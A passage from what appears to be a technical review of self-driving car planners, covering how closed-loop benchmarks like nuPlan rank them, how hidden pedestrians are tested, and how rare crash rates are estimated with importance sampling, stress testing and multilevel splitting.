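Mobileye's 2017 argument for explicit rules is based on how rare fatal crashes are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one per million hours of driving and argue that society will expect self-driving cars to be 1,000 times safer. At 30 mph, demonstrating human-level safety would take more than 30 million miles, and demonstrating the higher standard would take 30 billion. Any change to the planning software would require driving those miles again. Proving that the planner obeys explicit rules does not require this driving, and after a death investigators could see which rule or assumption had failed.

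Waymo has since driven 200 million driverless miles. That total exceeds the lower figure, so road data are more useful than they seemed in 2017, but it is still far short of the higher one. The main weakness of the argument for rules is that the proof covers only planning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by requiring at least two independent systems that can each detect any object.

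### How combinations fail

It is hard to make detectors' errors independent. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same person once in 100 million. If 1% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as glare or an unusual posture, those causes alone make both miss the same person once in a million. When a van hides the person, all of the car's sensors miss them.

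A safety check that uses the planner's own list of objects or its predictions has the same problem. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 collisions that remained in Mosaic to noisy perception and the constant-velocity forecast, which every version shared, and most of the others to flaws in the benchmark. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but also says that the model generating the trajectories produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo does not explain how much the layer relies on those signals, so it is unclear how independent the layer is.

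Reachable sets avoid part of this problem because the car does not have to detect the person, but it still has to know which areas it cannot see. If perception wrongly marks the gap behind a van as visible and empty, the safety check will leave out anyone who might be standing there.

The fallback can be dangerous too. Stopping is usually safe in the car's own lane, but Orzechowski and colleagues point out that a full stop is not a safe state when the car is crossing or joining another lane. Mosaic brakes in a straight line without checking that this is safe, and the RSS formula gives the gap a driver behind would need to avoid a collision. If both cars are travelling at 11.2 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap must be 6.2 m when the self-driving car brakes at 4.05 m/s² and 13.8 m when it brakes at 8 m/s². A driver 10 m behind would therefore avoid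 the car in the first case but hit it in the second. That risk may be justified for a real pedestrian but not for a false detection, and five of Mosaic's remaining collisions involved false or unstable detections.

If the fallback manoeuvre brakes more gently, the car has to drive more cautiously, because it takes longer to stop and other road users can move further in that time. Orzechowski and colleagues chose a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise. With that limit, the car in the worked example would have to pass each gap at 6.2 m/s instead of 7.9 m/s, and the delay over 40 gaps would rise from 45 s to 87 s. In all their scenarios, the fail-safe manoeuvre took over even when there was no other traffic. They say a better planner would mostly avoid this by slowing down earlier.

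The planner can also reduce the delay, without weakening the bound, by moving the car half a metre away from the stopped vehicles for a better view. This would cut the total delay over 40 gaps from the original 45 s to 22 s. The planner has to find this move because a filter that makes the smallest possible change to each command does not search for it.

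## Comparing planners in closed-loop tests

Most of the planners described so far have a score on nuPlan, but these scores are not a reliable way to rank them. The order changes with the simulated traffic and the choice of scenes, and a planner can score very well without ever allowing for a person it cannot see.

### How the nuPlan score works

nuPlan puts the planner in charge of one car in a recorded city scene for 15 s. The most common set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 14 types, such as starting a left turn or waiting for a pedestrian. In the non-reactive version, everyone else repeats their recorded movements. In the reactive version, the other vehicles follow the IDM, but pedestrians still repeat their recordings.

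Each scene receives a score from 0 to 100. An at-fault collision, leaving the road, driving against the traffic or making hardly any progress normally reduces it to zero. *Shift & Drift* (2026) gives the minimum progress as 20% of the human driver's. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress, speed-limit compliance, comfort and time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit something if everyone kept their current speed. The planner's final score is the mean over all scenes.

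This formula penalizes slowing down beside the row of stopped vehicles. Suppose the recorded driver held 25 mph and covered 168 m in the 15 s. A planner that slows to 17.6 mph for the 30 m around one gap ends up 12.5 m behind, with 93% of the driver's progress. If progress makes up 30% of the weighted average, the planner scores about 97.8 instead of 100. A collision scores zero, so slowing down raises the mean score across such scenes only if someone steps out in more than about 2.2% of them. At school drop-off the chance is 0.1%, so a planner tuned for the highest score would hold its speed even there.

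### How rules beat learning in 2023

PDM-Hybrid, which won the 2023 nuPlan competition, adds a learned path adjustment to PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that picks among 15 IDM proposals. Both versions score 92.1 on reactive Val14 in the comparison by Le Large and colleagues, so the learned adjustment did not improve the driving. Jin and colleagues list scores of 54.5 and 72.0 for two learned planners of that period, both below plain IDM's 77.3.

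The test suited PDM-Closed in some ways. The planner rates its proposals with a function that closely resembles the nuPlan score, as Look (2026) points out in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. It also received a detailed map and the recorded position of every road user, rather than a car's own live detections. But a planner can do well without copying the metric. Look built a textbook planner that follows the mapped route and rates trajectories with its own cost function. It scored 90.4, though Look tuned the function's weights against the official score on 84 training scenes.

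### Current scores

The table gives published scores from tests with reactive traffic. Test14-hard has 272 difficult scenes. interPlan adds obstacles, extra road users and new destinations to nuPlan scenes.

In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed into RAD, which can change lanes and look for a new path at every step. The RAD-LAD planner adds proposals from a planner built on a small language model. Diffusion Planner and the planner in *ExecDiffuser* (2026) learned from recordings.

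| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 77.3 | 62.3 | 31.2 |
| Look's route-following planner | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| RAD | Rules | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| Hi-Drive | POMDP | 92.6 | 81.3 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.4 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| ExecDiffuser | Imitation | 87.1 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | – | – |
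| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | – | – |
| RAD-LAD | Hybrid | 92.4 | 81.4 | 74 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | Hybrid | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

On Val14, seven planners, including every type except imitation, score between 92.1 and 94.2. Such small differences depend on very few scenes. A scene that drops from 100 to zero lowers a planner's score by 0.09 points, so Mosaic's lead of 0.4 over GIGAFLOW equals about four such drops. Le Large and colleagues judge that no planner could have avoided ten of Mosaic's 16 remaining at-fault collisions, partly because some scenes began with a crash under way or about to happen. Those ten scenes lowered Mosaic's score by about 0.9 points.

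A replay of the human driver's recorded drive scores only 80.3 on reactive Val14 because it cannot respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the real traffic. A higher score is therefore not evidence that a planner drives better than a person.

The score also depends on the controller that carries out the plan. Ghosh and colleagues replaced nuPlan's standard controller with a more accurate one, and the score of their language-model planner, LAD, rose from 78.4 to 82.5 with no change to the planner. CaRL outputs control commands directly, so its score doesn't depend on a separate controller.

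An assessor can judge safety better from collision counts than from the total score. On Val14, Hi-Drive and the 2023 competition winner are half a point apart, but Hi-Drive collided in about 9 scenes and the winner in about 24. On Test14-hard, Hi-Drive leads by five points with about 12 collisions to the winner's 13, so most of that lead comes from better progress. A planner can also become safer and lose points. In *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026), a new planner raised the collision part of the Val14 score from 93.0 to 94.0, but its total fell from 82.7 to 81.4 because it made less progress.

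### How the ranking changes with the test

Test14-hard puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage because the benchmark was built from scenes in which PDM-Closed fails. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many of these scenes are hard only for a planner that cannot change lanes. PDM-Closed's disadvantage is even larger on interPlan, where it scores 41.2 and RAD scores 72. Anyone who judged all rule-based planners by PDM-Closed would badly underrate them.

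interPlan has ten scenes with jaywalking pedestrians. Le Large and colleagues report 53.6 for PDM-Closed, 78.4 for the largely learned FlowDrive\* and 86.2 for Mosaic. Fan and colleagues had found PDM-Closed better with jaywalkers than an earlier diffusion planner. With ten scenes, a single collision can move the average by 10 points, so this result cannot settle the question.

The behaviour of the other cars matters too. Because an IDM car responds only to the vehicle ahead, it may turn across the tested car's path at a junction without giving way. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces IDM with a diffusion model of human traffic. The model controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, while the others follow their recorded paths. The vehicles it controls can yield, edge around each other and change lanes.

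| Planner | Test14-random: IDM traffic → learned traffic | Test14-hard: IDM traffic → learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 72.4 → 70.8 | 62.3 → 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 → 90.6 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 → 85.0 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 → 88.5 | 68.8 → 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 → 94.3 | 68.8 → 85.9 |

PDM-Closed still scores highest on the randomly chosen scenes, but it scores below both learned planners on the hard ones. One older learned planner lost points in the new traffic, so learning alone does not guarantee a higher score.

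Peng and colleagues consider their version fairer. It is more realistic by their measures, but it may favour learned planners. The jump in the human replay's score suggests that the new traffic stays close to the recordings. A planner trained to copy those recordings would then mostly encounter situations similar to its training data. A ranking that holds in both kinds of traffic deserves more trust than one that holds in only one.

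### Textbook planners inside an end-to-end model

Look also tested planners using an end-to-end model's own perception. UniAD, published in 2023, turns camera images into tracked objects, forecasts and a map of the drivable area, and a learned planner then produces the path. Look replaced only that planner with sixteen textbook ones, each combining one of four ways of finding a path with one of four ways of choosing the trajectory along it. UniAD's planner and the sixteen replacements all sent six waypoints to the same controller, so any difference in driving comes from the planner.

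The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from 3D reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. Its HD-Score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by an average score for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, six of them by more than two standard errors, and the other seven scored lower. The best textbook planner, which scored 41.8, uses hybrid A\* to search for a drivable path around obstacles and then optimizes the trajectory.

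| What the inserted car does | Gain from the best textbook planner | Its score | Score of UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 18.8 (standard error 4.2) | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Comes towards the tested car | 17.8 (4.1) | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crosses its path | 15.1 (8.0) | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Drives the same way | 10.8 (3.4) | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| No car inserted | 8.1 (3.0) | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steers at the tested car | −1.0 (2.8) | 12.9 | 13.9 |

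UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. The textbook planner's gain was largest, at 14.6 points, where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, so lower speed does not explain the improvement. When another car steered at the tested car, the textbook planner relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not include the turn. In some of these runs, UniAD's planner had already passed, while the slower textbook planner was still in the other car's path.

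Replacing only the planner also helps to explain crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test cannot separate bad planning from bad perception.

The main limit of this comparison is that UniAD is an older model, and better learned ones now exist. On the same scenarios, the learned model WA-JEPA scores 44.9. TerraTransfer++ scores 54.7 in a different version of the test, although it is given the recorded route's endpoint. HUGSIM also does not penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to pass a stationary car. Many scenarios are variants of the same scenes, so the standard errors probably understate the true uncertainty.

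The textbook planners also ranked differently in the two tests. The best one in HUGSIM scored 84.0 on reactive Val14. Another type scored 90.4 on reactive Val14 but only 34.9 in HUGSIM.

HUGSIM inserts only cars, and the textbook planners avoid only the road users that UniAD detects. Nothing would make these planners slow down beside the row of stopped vehicles in case it hid a person.

### Hidden hazards with a chosen warning time

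In the worked example, the person comes into view 0.54 s before the car would reach them at 25 mph. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, built a test in which the tester chooses this warning time. It works as follows:

1. Take a recorded scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and have a reference car follow the recorded route using the IDM.
2. Choose where and when a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle would hit the reference car, and how long before that they become visible. Generate a movement that meets both times.
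3. Search up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that avoids the collision. If one works when the car starts it at first sight, label the case Reactive. If the search finds one only with an earlier view, label it Anticipatory.
4. Let the planner under test drive, first without any information about road users it could not see, then with the obstacles made transparent.

If the car could only brake, the worked example would be an Anticipatory case. With 1 s of warning, the car would be 11.2 m away, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

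Ma and colleagues compared three versions of the IDM with PDM-Closed and a learned planner, LatentDriver. The plain IDM responds only to traffic it can see, the cautious version drives more slowly, and the occlusion-aware version adds imagined road users behind obstacles. The table shows the results for 61 Anticipatory tests with pedestrians:

| Planner | Collisions, pedestrian hidden | Collisions, obstacles transparent | Successful runs, pedestrian hidden | Distance in 4 s with no pedestrian |
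|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IDM | 100% | 7.2% | 0% | 40.9 m |
| Cautious IDM | 11.6% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 23.9 m |
| Occlusion-aware IDM | 23.7% | 7.2% | 9.9% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 53.5% | 11.1% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 73.9% | 7.4% | 45.6 m |

The plain IDM needed only an earlier view to avoid collisions. PDM-Closed still collided in more than half of the tests when it could see through the obstacles, perhaps because it assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity and so predicts that a standing pedestrian will stay still. An earlier view made no difference to LatentDriver. Ma and colleagues think this is probably because its input covers only 80 by 20 m, which can leave out a visible pedestrian.

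The two slower versions of the IDM had far fewer collisions but only slightly more successful runs. A run cannot count as a success if the car arrives too late for the planned encounter or never triggers a waiting pedestrian to start walking, so some of the avoided collisions may be encounters that did not take place as planned. The occlusion-aware version, which adds imagined road users, was slower than the cautious one and still collided more often.

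Ma and colleagues then varied the warning time while keeping the place and time of the conflict the same. With cyclists, PDM-Closed collided in 59.1% of cases with 1 s of warning and in 5.5% with 3 s. LatentDriver did worse with more warning. In 29 situations it avoided the cyclist with 1 s of warning but hit them with 3 s. In these cases it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so with the short warning it probably got past before the cyclist arrived. With 3 s of warning it usually did not brake. A test that used only the short warning would have counted those 29 cases as successes. The comparison is imperfect because a cyclist who appears later has to ride faster to reach the same point on time.

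PDM-Closed had 56 collisions that occurred when a person was hidden but not when the obstacles were transparent. According to the labels, a safe manoeuvre was still available in 35 of them when the person first became visible. Comparing the two conditions therefore doesn't establish that a crash was unavoidable once the person appeared, although it is often read that way.

In OnCue, the other traffic repeats its recorded movements, so it cannot make way for the inserted road user. In 124 of the 644 tests, the inserted road user ran into a recorded road user. Leaving these tests out did not change the trends for pedestrians and cyclists.

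### Risky pedestrians in camera images

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, tested seven end-to-end driving models on rendered camera images. They rebuilt 88 nuScenes scenes in 3D and inserted pedestrians who walk into the car's path. A separate model, trained partly on 422 recorded conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians, generated the pedestrians' movements. The driving models' average HD-Score fell from 88.8 in the original scenes to 47.4 with the inserted pedestrians.

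The test was open-loop, however, so none of the models could benefit later from slowing down early. The route counted as over at the first moment when a collision would occur within 0.5 s. That rule accounts for most of the drop in scores, since average route completion fell from 97% to 60%. The score divided by route completion, a rough measure of the remaining driving quality, fell only from about 92 to 79.

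The pedestrians deliberately try to collide with the car. The study does not vary occlusion and, unlike OnCue, does not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Its results are also little help in identifying the best model, because six of the seven scored between 47.7 and 51.9 with the pedestrians. UniAD scored lowest both with the pedestrians (30.2) and without them (62.4), which supports the objection that it was an easy model for textbook planners to beat.

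### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Give every planner the same perception and a controller that suits its output. Change one part at a time, and keep failed runs in the average. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a run that the planner does not complete stays in the total and scores zero.
2. Use traffic that reacts to the car, and repeat the test with a second model of that traffic. Find out whether pedestrians react too, since in nuPlan they do not.
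3. Hide road users from the planner until the car has a line of sight to them. Vary the warning time, and include warnings too short for braking to prevent the collision. Run each scene again with nobody hidden in it, and report the delay next to the collisions and impact speeds.
4. Check whether the planner's scoring function or training reward copies the test's metric. If it does, judge the planner by other measures as well. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examined a planner called Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. Its nuPlan score and progress rose, but so did its peaks of jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration that passengers feel.

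## Estimating the rate of rare crashes in simulation

A closed-loop benchmark can show which of two planners collides less often in a chosen set of scenes, but not how often a car using either planner would crash in ordinary traffic, which regulators and insurers need to know. Crashes are so rare that simulating ordinary traffic and counting them takes far too long.

### Why counting crashes is slow

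Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million, so p = 10⁻⁶. In N simulated trips the tester expects pN crashes, and chance makes that count vary by about √(pN). The relative error is therefore about

√(pN) / (pN) = 1/√(pN).

For an error of 10%, pN must be 100, so the tester needs 100 million trips. If the car is ten times safer, the tester needs ten times as many trips.

### Importance sampling

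Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for the change. Let x stand for everything random in one trip, P(x) for its probability in ordinary traffic, and I(x) for a number that is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if not. The crash probability is

p = Σₓ P(x) I(x).

The tester now alters the simulation so that trip x has probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

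p = Σₓ q(x) [P(x)/q(x)] I(x).

This is the average of W(x) I(x) over trips in the altered simulation, where W(x) = P(x)/q(x) is the weight of the trip. From n such trips, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ W(xᵢ) I(xᵢ).

The weight is a product of ratios, one for each random event. If the probability that a driver cuts in is 1 in 1,000 in ordinary traffic and 1 in 10 in the altered simulation, each cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.01.

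Suppose the altered simulation crashes in 10% of runs and every crash has a weight of 1/100,000. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁶, as before. Its relative error after n runs is √(0.9/(0.1n)) = 3/√n, which falls to 10% at n = 900. The tester therefore needs 900 runs, about 90 of which crash, instead of 100 million. In practice, weights differ from crash to crash, which increases the number of runs needed.

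### A crash that the altered simulation never produces

The correction works only if q(x) is above zero for every trip that could end in a crash. Suppose a car can crash because a vehicle cuts in too closely or because a person steps out from between stopped vehicles, and each kind of crash has a probability of one in a million per trip. The tester makes cut-ins more frequent but forgets to include pedestrians stepping out. After 900 runs, the estimate is one crash per million trips, with an error bar of 10%. The true rate is two per million, and further runs would shrink the error bar without correcting the estimate.

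Including pedestrians at their natural frequency makes the estimate correct on average, but nearly every tester would still report half the risk, because the chance that 900 runs include a pedestrian crash is below 0.1%. If one does occur, its weight is 1, so it raises the estimate to more than 500 times the true rate.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate without any warning in the data. In its example, a failure occurs when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and the tester shifts the distribution toward the high values. If each extreme lies 4.75 standard deviations from the centre, each has a probability of about one in a million. After the shift, half the runs reach the high extreme, but the low one is now 9.5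 standard deviations away and practically no run reaches it. The estimate settles on half the true value, and the usual measure of its error does not reveal the problem. Methods that learn the altered distribution from earlier failures run the same risk, because they have no data on the failures they missed.

Arief and colleagues address this by calculating an upper limit on the failure rate instead. They train a classifier to identify a region of conditions that contains every failure, then sample around all the most likely points in that region. The limit is guaranteed only if making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. A person stepping into the road can violate this assumption. If they step out later, the car has less room to brake, but if they step out later still, the car has already passed.

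### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning algorithm controls the random events in the simulator and earns the most reward for reaching a failure through likely events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The algorithm chose the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements. It received a penalty of log(1 + M) at each step, where M measures how unusual its choices were, and a penalty of at least 10,000 if the run ended without a collision. It therefore scored best when it caused a collision through nearly ordinary behaviour. The car followed a version of the IDM that responded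 only to pedestrians already in the road, and the algorithm exploited this to cause collisions.

Such a search finds weaknesses but does not measure how often they cause crashes. The crash rate is the sum of P(x) over all trips that end in a crash, and the search returns only a few of those trips. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the search also tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same kinds of failure. They found more varied failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search.

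The method is still useful before importance sampling, because the altered simulation must include each kind of failure the method finds. Lee describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which suits comparing a model-based planner with a learned policy.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does give a rate. It breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, such as coming within 5 m of another road user, then within 1 m, then touching. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) writes the failure probability as a product, in which each factor is the chance of reaching one level from the level before. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, use an adaptive version that chooses the levels as it goes:

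1. Run N simulations and score how close each one came to failure.
2. Discard the safest runs. The share that remains estimates the chance of reaching that level.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one. Cut the copy at the moment it first reached the level, and continue from there with new random events.
4. Repeat until the level is failure itself, then multiply the shares.

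If a run has a 10% chance of getting through each of six successive levels, its chance of crashing is one in a million. In the ideal case, estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% takes 5,400 runs per level, or about 30,000 runs in total, most of them partial.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested the method on a highway lane change in which the only random events were errors in the car's perception. It gave better estimates than plain simulation or importance sampling, from fewer runs. They argue that importance sampling works best when an error at a single moment causes the failure, whereas driving failures often build up over many steps. Splitting can also help to find the kinds of failure that importance sampling must cover. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used splitting to discover separate kinds of failure and then trained a generative model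 on them.

Splitting needs a score that rises gradually, which may not happen when the danger is a hidden person. If the simulator uses a single random draw, with a chance of 1 in 100,000, to decide whether someone steps out of a gap, all runs look equally safe until it happens, so there is no intermediate level to copy runs from. The tester can create one by dividing the event into two steps. If 1 gap in 1,000 hides a person and 1 in 100 of those people steps out, the runs with someone in the gap can form the intermediate level.

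### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses a neural network to perform importance sampling on the surrounding traffic. The network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, while all the other vehicles drive naturally. Training rewards the network for reducing the variance of the crash estimate.

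Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task because nearly all driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. In their main experiment, on 400 m of two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of time steps. They then checked the result against plain simulation:

| | Plain simulation | Altered simulation |
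|---|---|---|
| Runs in the check | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per run, before weighting | 1.58 in 10 million | 3.21 in 1,000 |
| Runs needed for a margin of ±30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the crash rate agreed with plain simulation, as did the mix of crash types and impact speeds. The speed-up was about 2,100 times. This agreement is stronger evidence than is available for most methods, but 234 million plain runs at that rate contain only about 37 crashes. The reference value therefore has an error of about 16%, and a type of crash that made up 1% of the risk would probably not have appeared in those runs.

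In one failed variant, the network learned from traffic that it was itself controlling. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

The largest speed-ups, of more than 100,000 times, come from two test tracks where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. A margin of ±30% took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. These results can't be checked against plain testing, which would take more than 20 million drives on each track.

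### The Michigan assessment

In October 2026 several of the same researchers published a two-part safety assessment that an outside body could run without access to a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competency test, which resembles a driving exam, and a crash-rate test. *Part II* applies both to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that may not match commercial ones.

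The competency test has 783 cases covering 14 skills. For each case, the researchers calculate how hard the car must brake or accelerate, or how quickly it must change lanes, to avoid a collision, and compare this with recorded human driving. They leave out trivial cases and impossible ones. The car drives each case three times, and a single collision means that it fails the skill. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14:

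| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 2.8% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
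| Vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Following a vehicle | 40 | 0% |
| Vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% |
| Person crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0% |

The result for people crossing away from a crosswalk is striking because the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the exact position of every road user. The car's usual speed in these cases was only 5 m/s.

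Leaving out impossible cases creates a gap in the test. The researchers exclude a case if the car, travelling at its own usual speed, would have to brake harder than 7.06 m/s². If a person appears 6 m ahead and stays in the way, a car doing 5 m/s must brake at 2.1 m/s², which counts as medium risk. A car doing 25 mph would need 10.4 m/s², so the test would drop the case. A car that drives too fast past stopped vehicles would therefore never be tested in the situation its speed makes dangerous.

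The crash-rate test needs realistic human mistakes, which recordings of normal driving seldom contain. Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance, at every moment, of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. They then adjust the probability of each kind of error, by no more than a factor of two per round, until the mix of simulated crashes matches real crash records. With only human-like drivers, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates are close partly because they tuned the errors to crash data.

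Importance sampling then makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the test multiplies how often people make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. The testers cannot see how the tested car works internally, so they estimate the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in its place.

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a virtual copy of the university's test track, which took 936 hours of computing. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years. Liu and colleagues estimate 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The comparison is rough because the simulation counts contacts below 5 mph, which drivers often do not report, but correcting for this could not plausibly eliminate such a large difference.

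A crash every 332 miles is frequent enough that plain simulation would have measured the crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. This result therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a car that crashes as rarely as human drivers do. The evidence for that case is still the 2023 check against plain simulation.

The researchers also ran the competency test on a real track. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 software passed all ten cases, five with a dummy vehicle turning left and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Even if the ten cases were equally hard, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

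### Building scenarios from real crashes

Many programs that generate crashes make the other driver speed up into the collision, whereas most real drivers brake just before impact. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with a system called CrashSim. It starts from a recorded scene of normal driving, in which a vision-language model picks a vehicle that could cause a crash. CrashSim then retrieves a similar crash from a library of reconstructed real ones and uses it to guide a diffusion model that generates everyone's movements.

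Emergency reactions such as hard braking took up 32% of the sequence in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% when Peng and colleagues removed the library. The mix of crash types was also close to that in US statistics. For an exact match, about 9% of the generated crashes would have to move to another of five broad categories.

The researchers used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it. On a normalized scale, the gap between the best and worst planners was 0.58 on nuCrash, compared with 0.08 on the ordinary scenes. The learned planners mainly had more severe collisions, while the rule-based ones tended to swerve or brake violently, or did not complete their routes.

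CrashSim does not produce a crash rate because its scenarios have no weights. It can reproduce the share of crashes that happen during lane changes, but not the number of miles driven between those crashes. Its crashes also involve only vehicles, so it does not test the car against a person stepping out from between vehicles.

A crash count should also exclude crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reruns each generated collision with a model of a careful and competent driver, taken from a United Nations regulation. That driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions generated from city scenes. Two other reference models would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1%, so the result depends on which model is used. When a person is hidden from view, it also depends on the reference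 driver's starting speed. A reference driver who takes over at 25 mph when the person is 6 m away cannot stop either, so the test would count the crash as unavoidable even though the car should have slowed down earlier.

### What the error bar leaves out

Importance sampling corrects for the altered probabilities q(x), but it relies on the ordinary probabilities P(x) being right. If people step out at 1 gap in 1,000 on real roads but at 1 in 100,000 in the simulator's ordinary traffic, the estimated rate of those crashes will be 100 times too low. More runs will not reveal this error, because the error bar measures only the variation from random sampling.

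Researchers therefore have to compare the simulated people with real ones. Matching the total number of crashes helps, but a simulator can do that with too many rear-end collisions and too few collisions with pedestrians. Feng and colleagues compared near misses as well as crashes, though only with their own plain simulation. The Michigan team compared crash types with local records. Neither comparison shows how people behave around a driverless car, and Liu and colleagues list the realism of human behaviour as one of two main gaps between their simulation and real roads.

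The other gap is that the Michigan simulation, like GIGAFLOW, hid nobody from the planner. A tester can hide people who are out of the car's sight, as OnCue does, or render sensor data, as HUGSIM does. Innes and Ramamoorthy use a statistical model of perception errors trained on real sensor data, which takes less computation than rendering and can make errors larger when an object is partly hidden.

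Simulation results can be most misleading when the planner and the simulator share a learned model of other people. Suppose both use a model trained on recordings that included no school streets, which puts the chance of someone stepping out at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000 at drop-off time. With a collision valued at 100,000 s of delay, the planner holds 25 mph. The simulation then produces one collision in 100,000 passes, which seems to confirm that slowing down was not worth the delay. On the real street there would be 100 collisions. A simulator built from different data could expose the error.

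Testers can at least check how much the estimated crash rate depends on P(x) without rerunning any simulations. Each recorded crash has weight P(x)/q(x), so they can substitute a different P(x) and recompute the rate. If people step out ten times as often as under the original P(x), each crash that involved one such person counts ten times as much.

### Testing explicit models and learned policies

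An explicit model shows a tester where to look for failures. Koren and colleagues' car ignores people outside the road, so a tester who knows this can guess how it will hit someone before running any search. Autoware.Universe once stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light because its prediction module did not take traffic lights into account, a limitation already listed in its manual. With a POMDP planner, a tester can even calculate the threshold probability of a pedestrian below which the car will hold its speed, then run cases on either side of that threshold.

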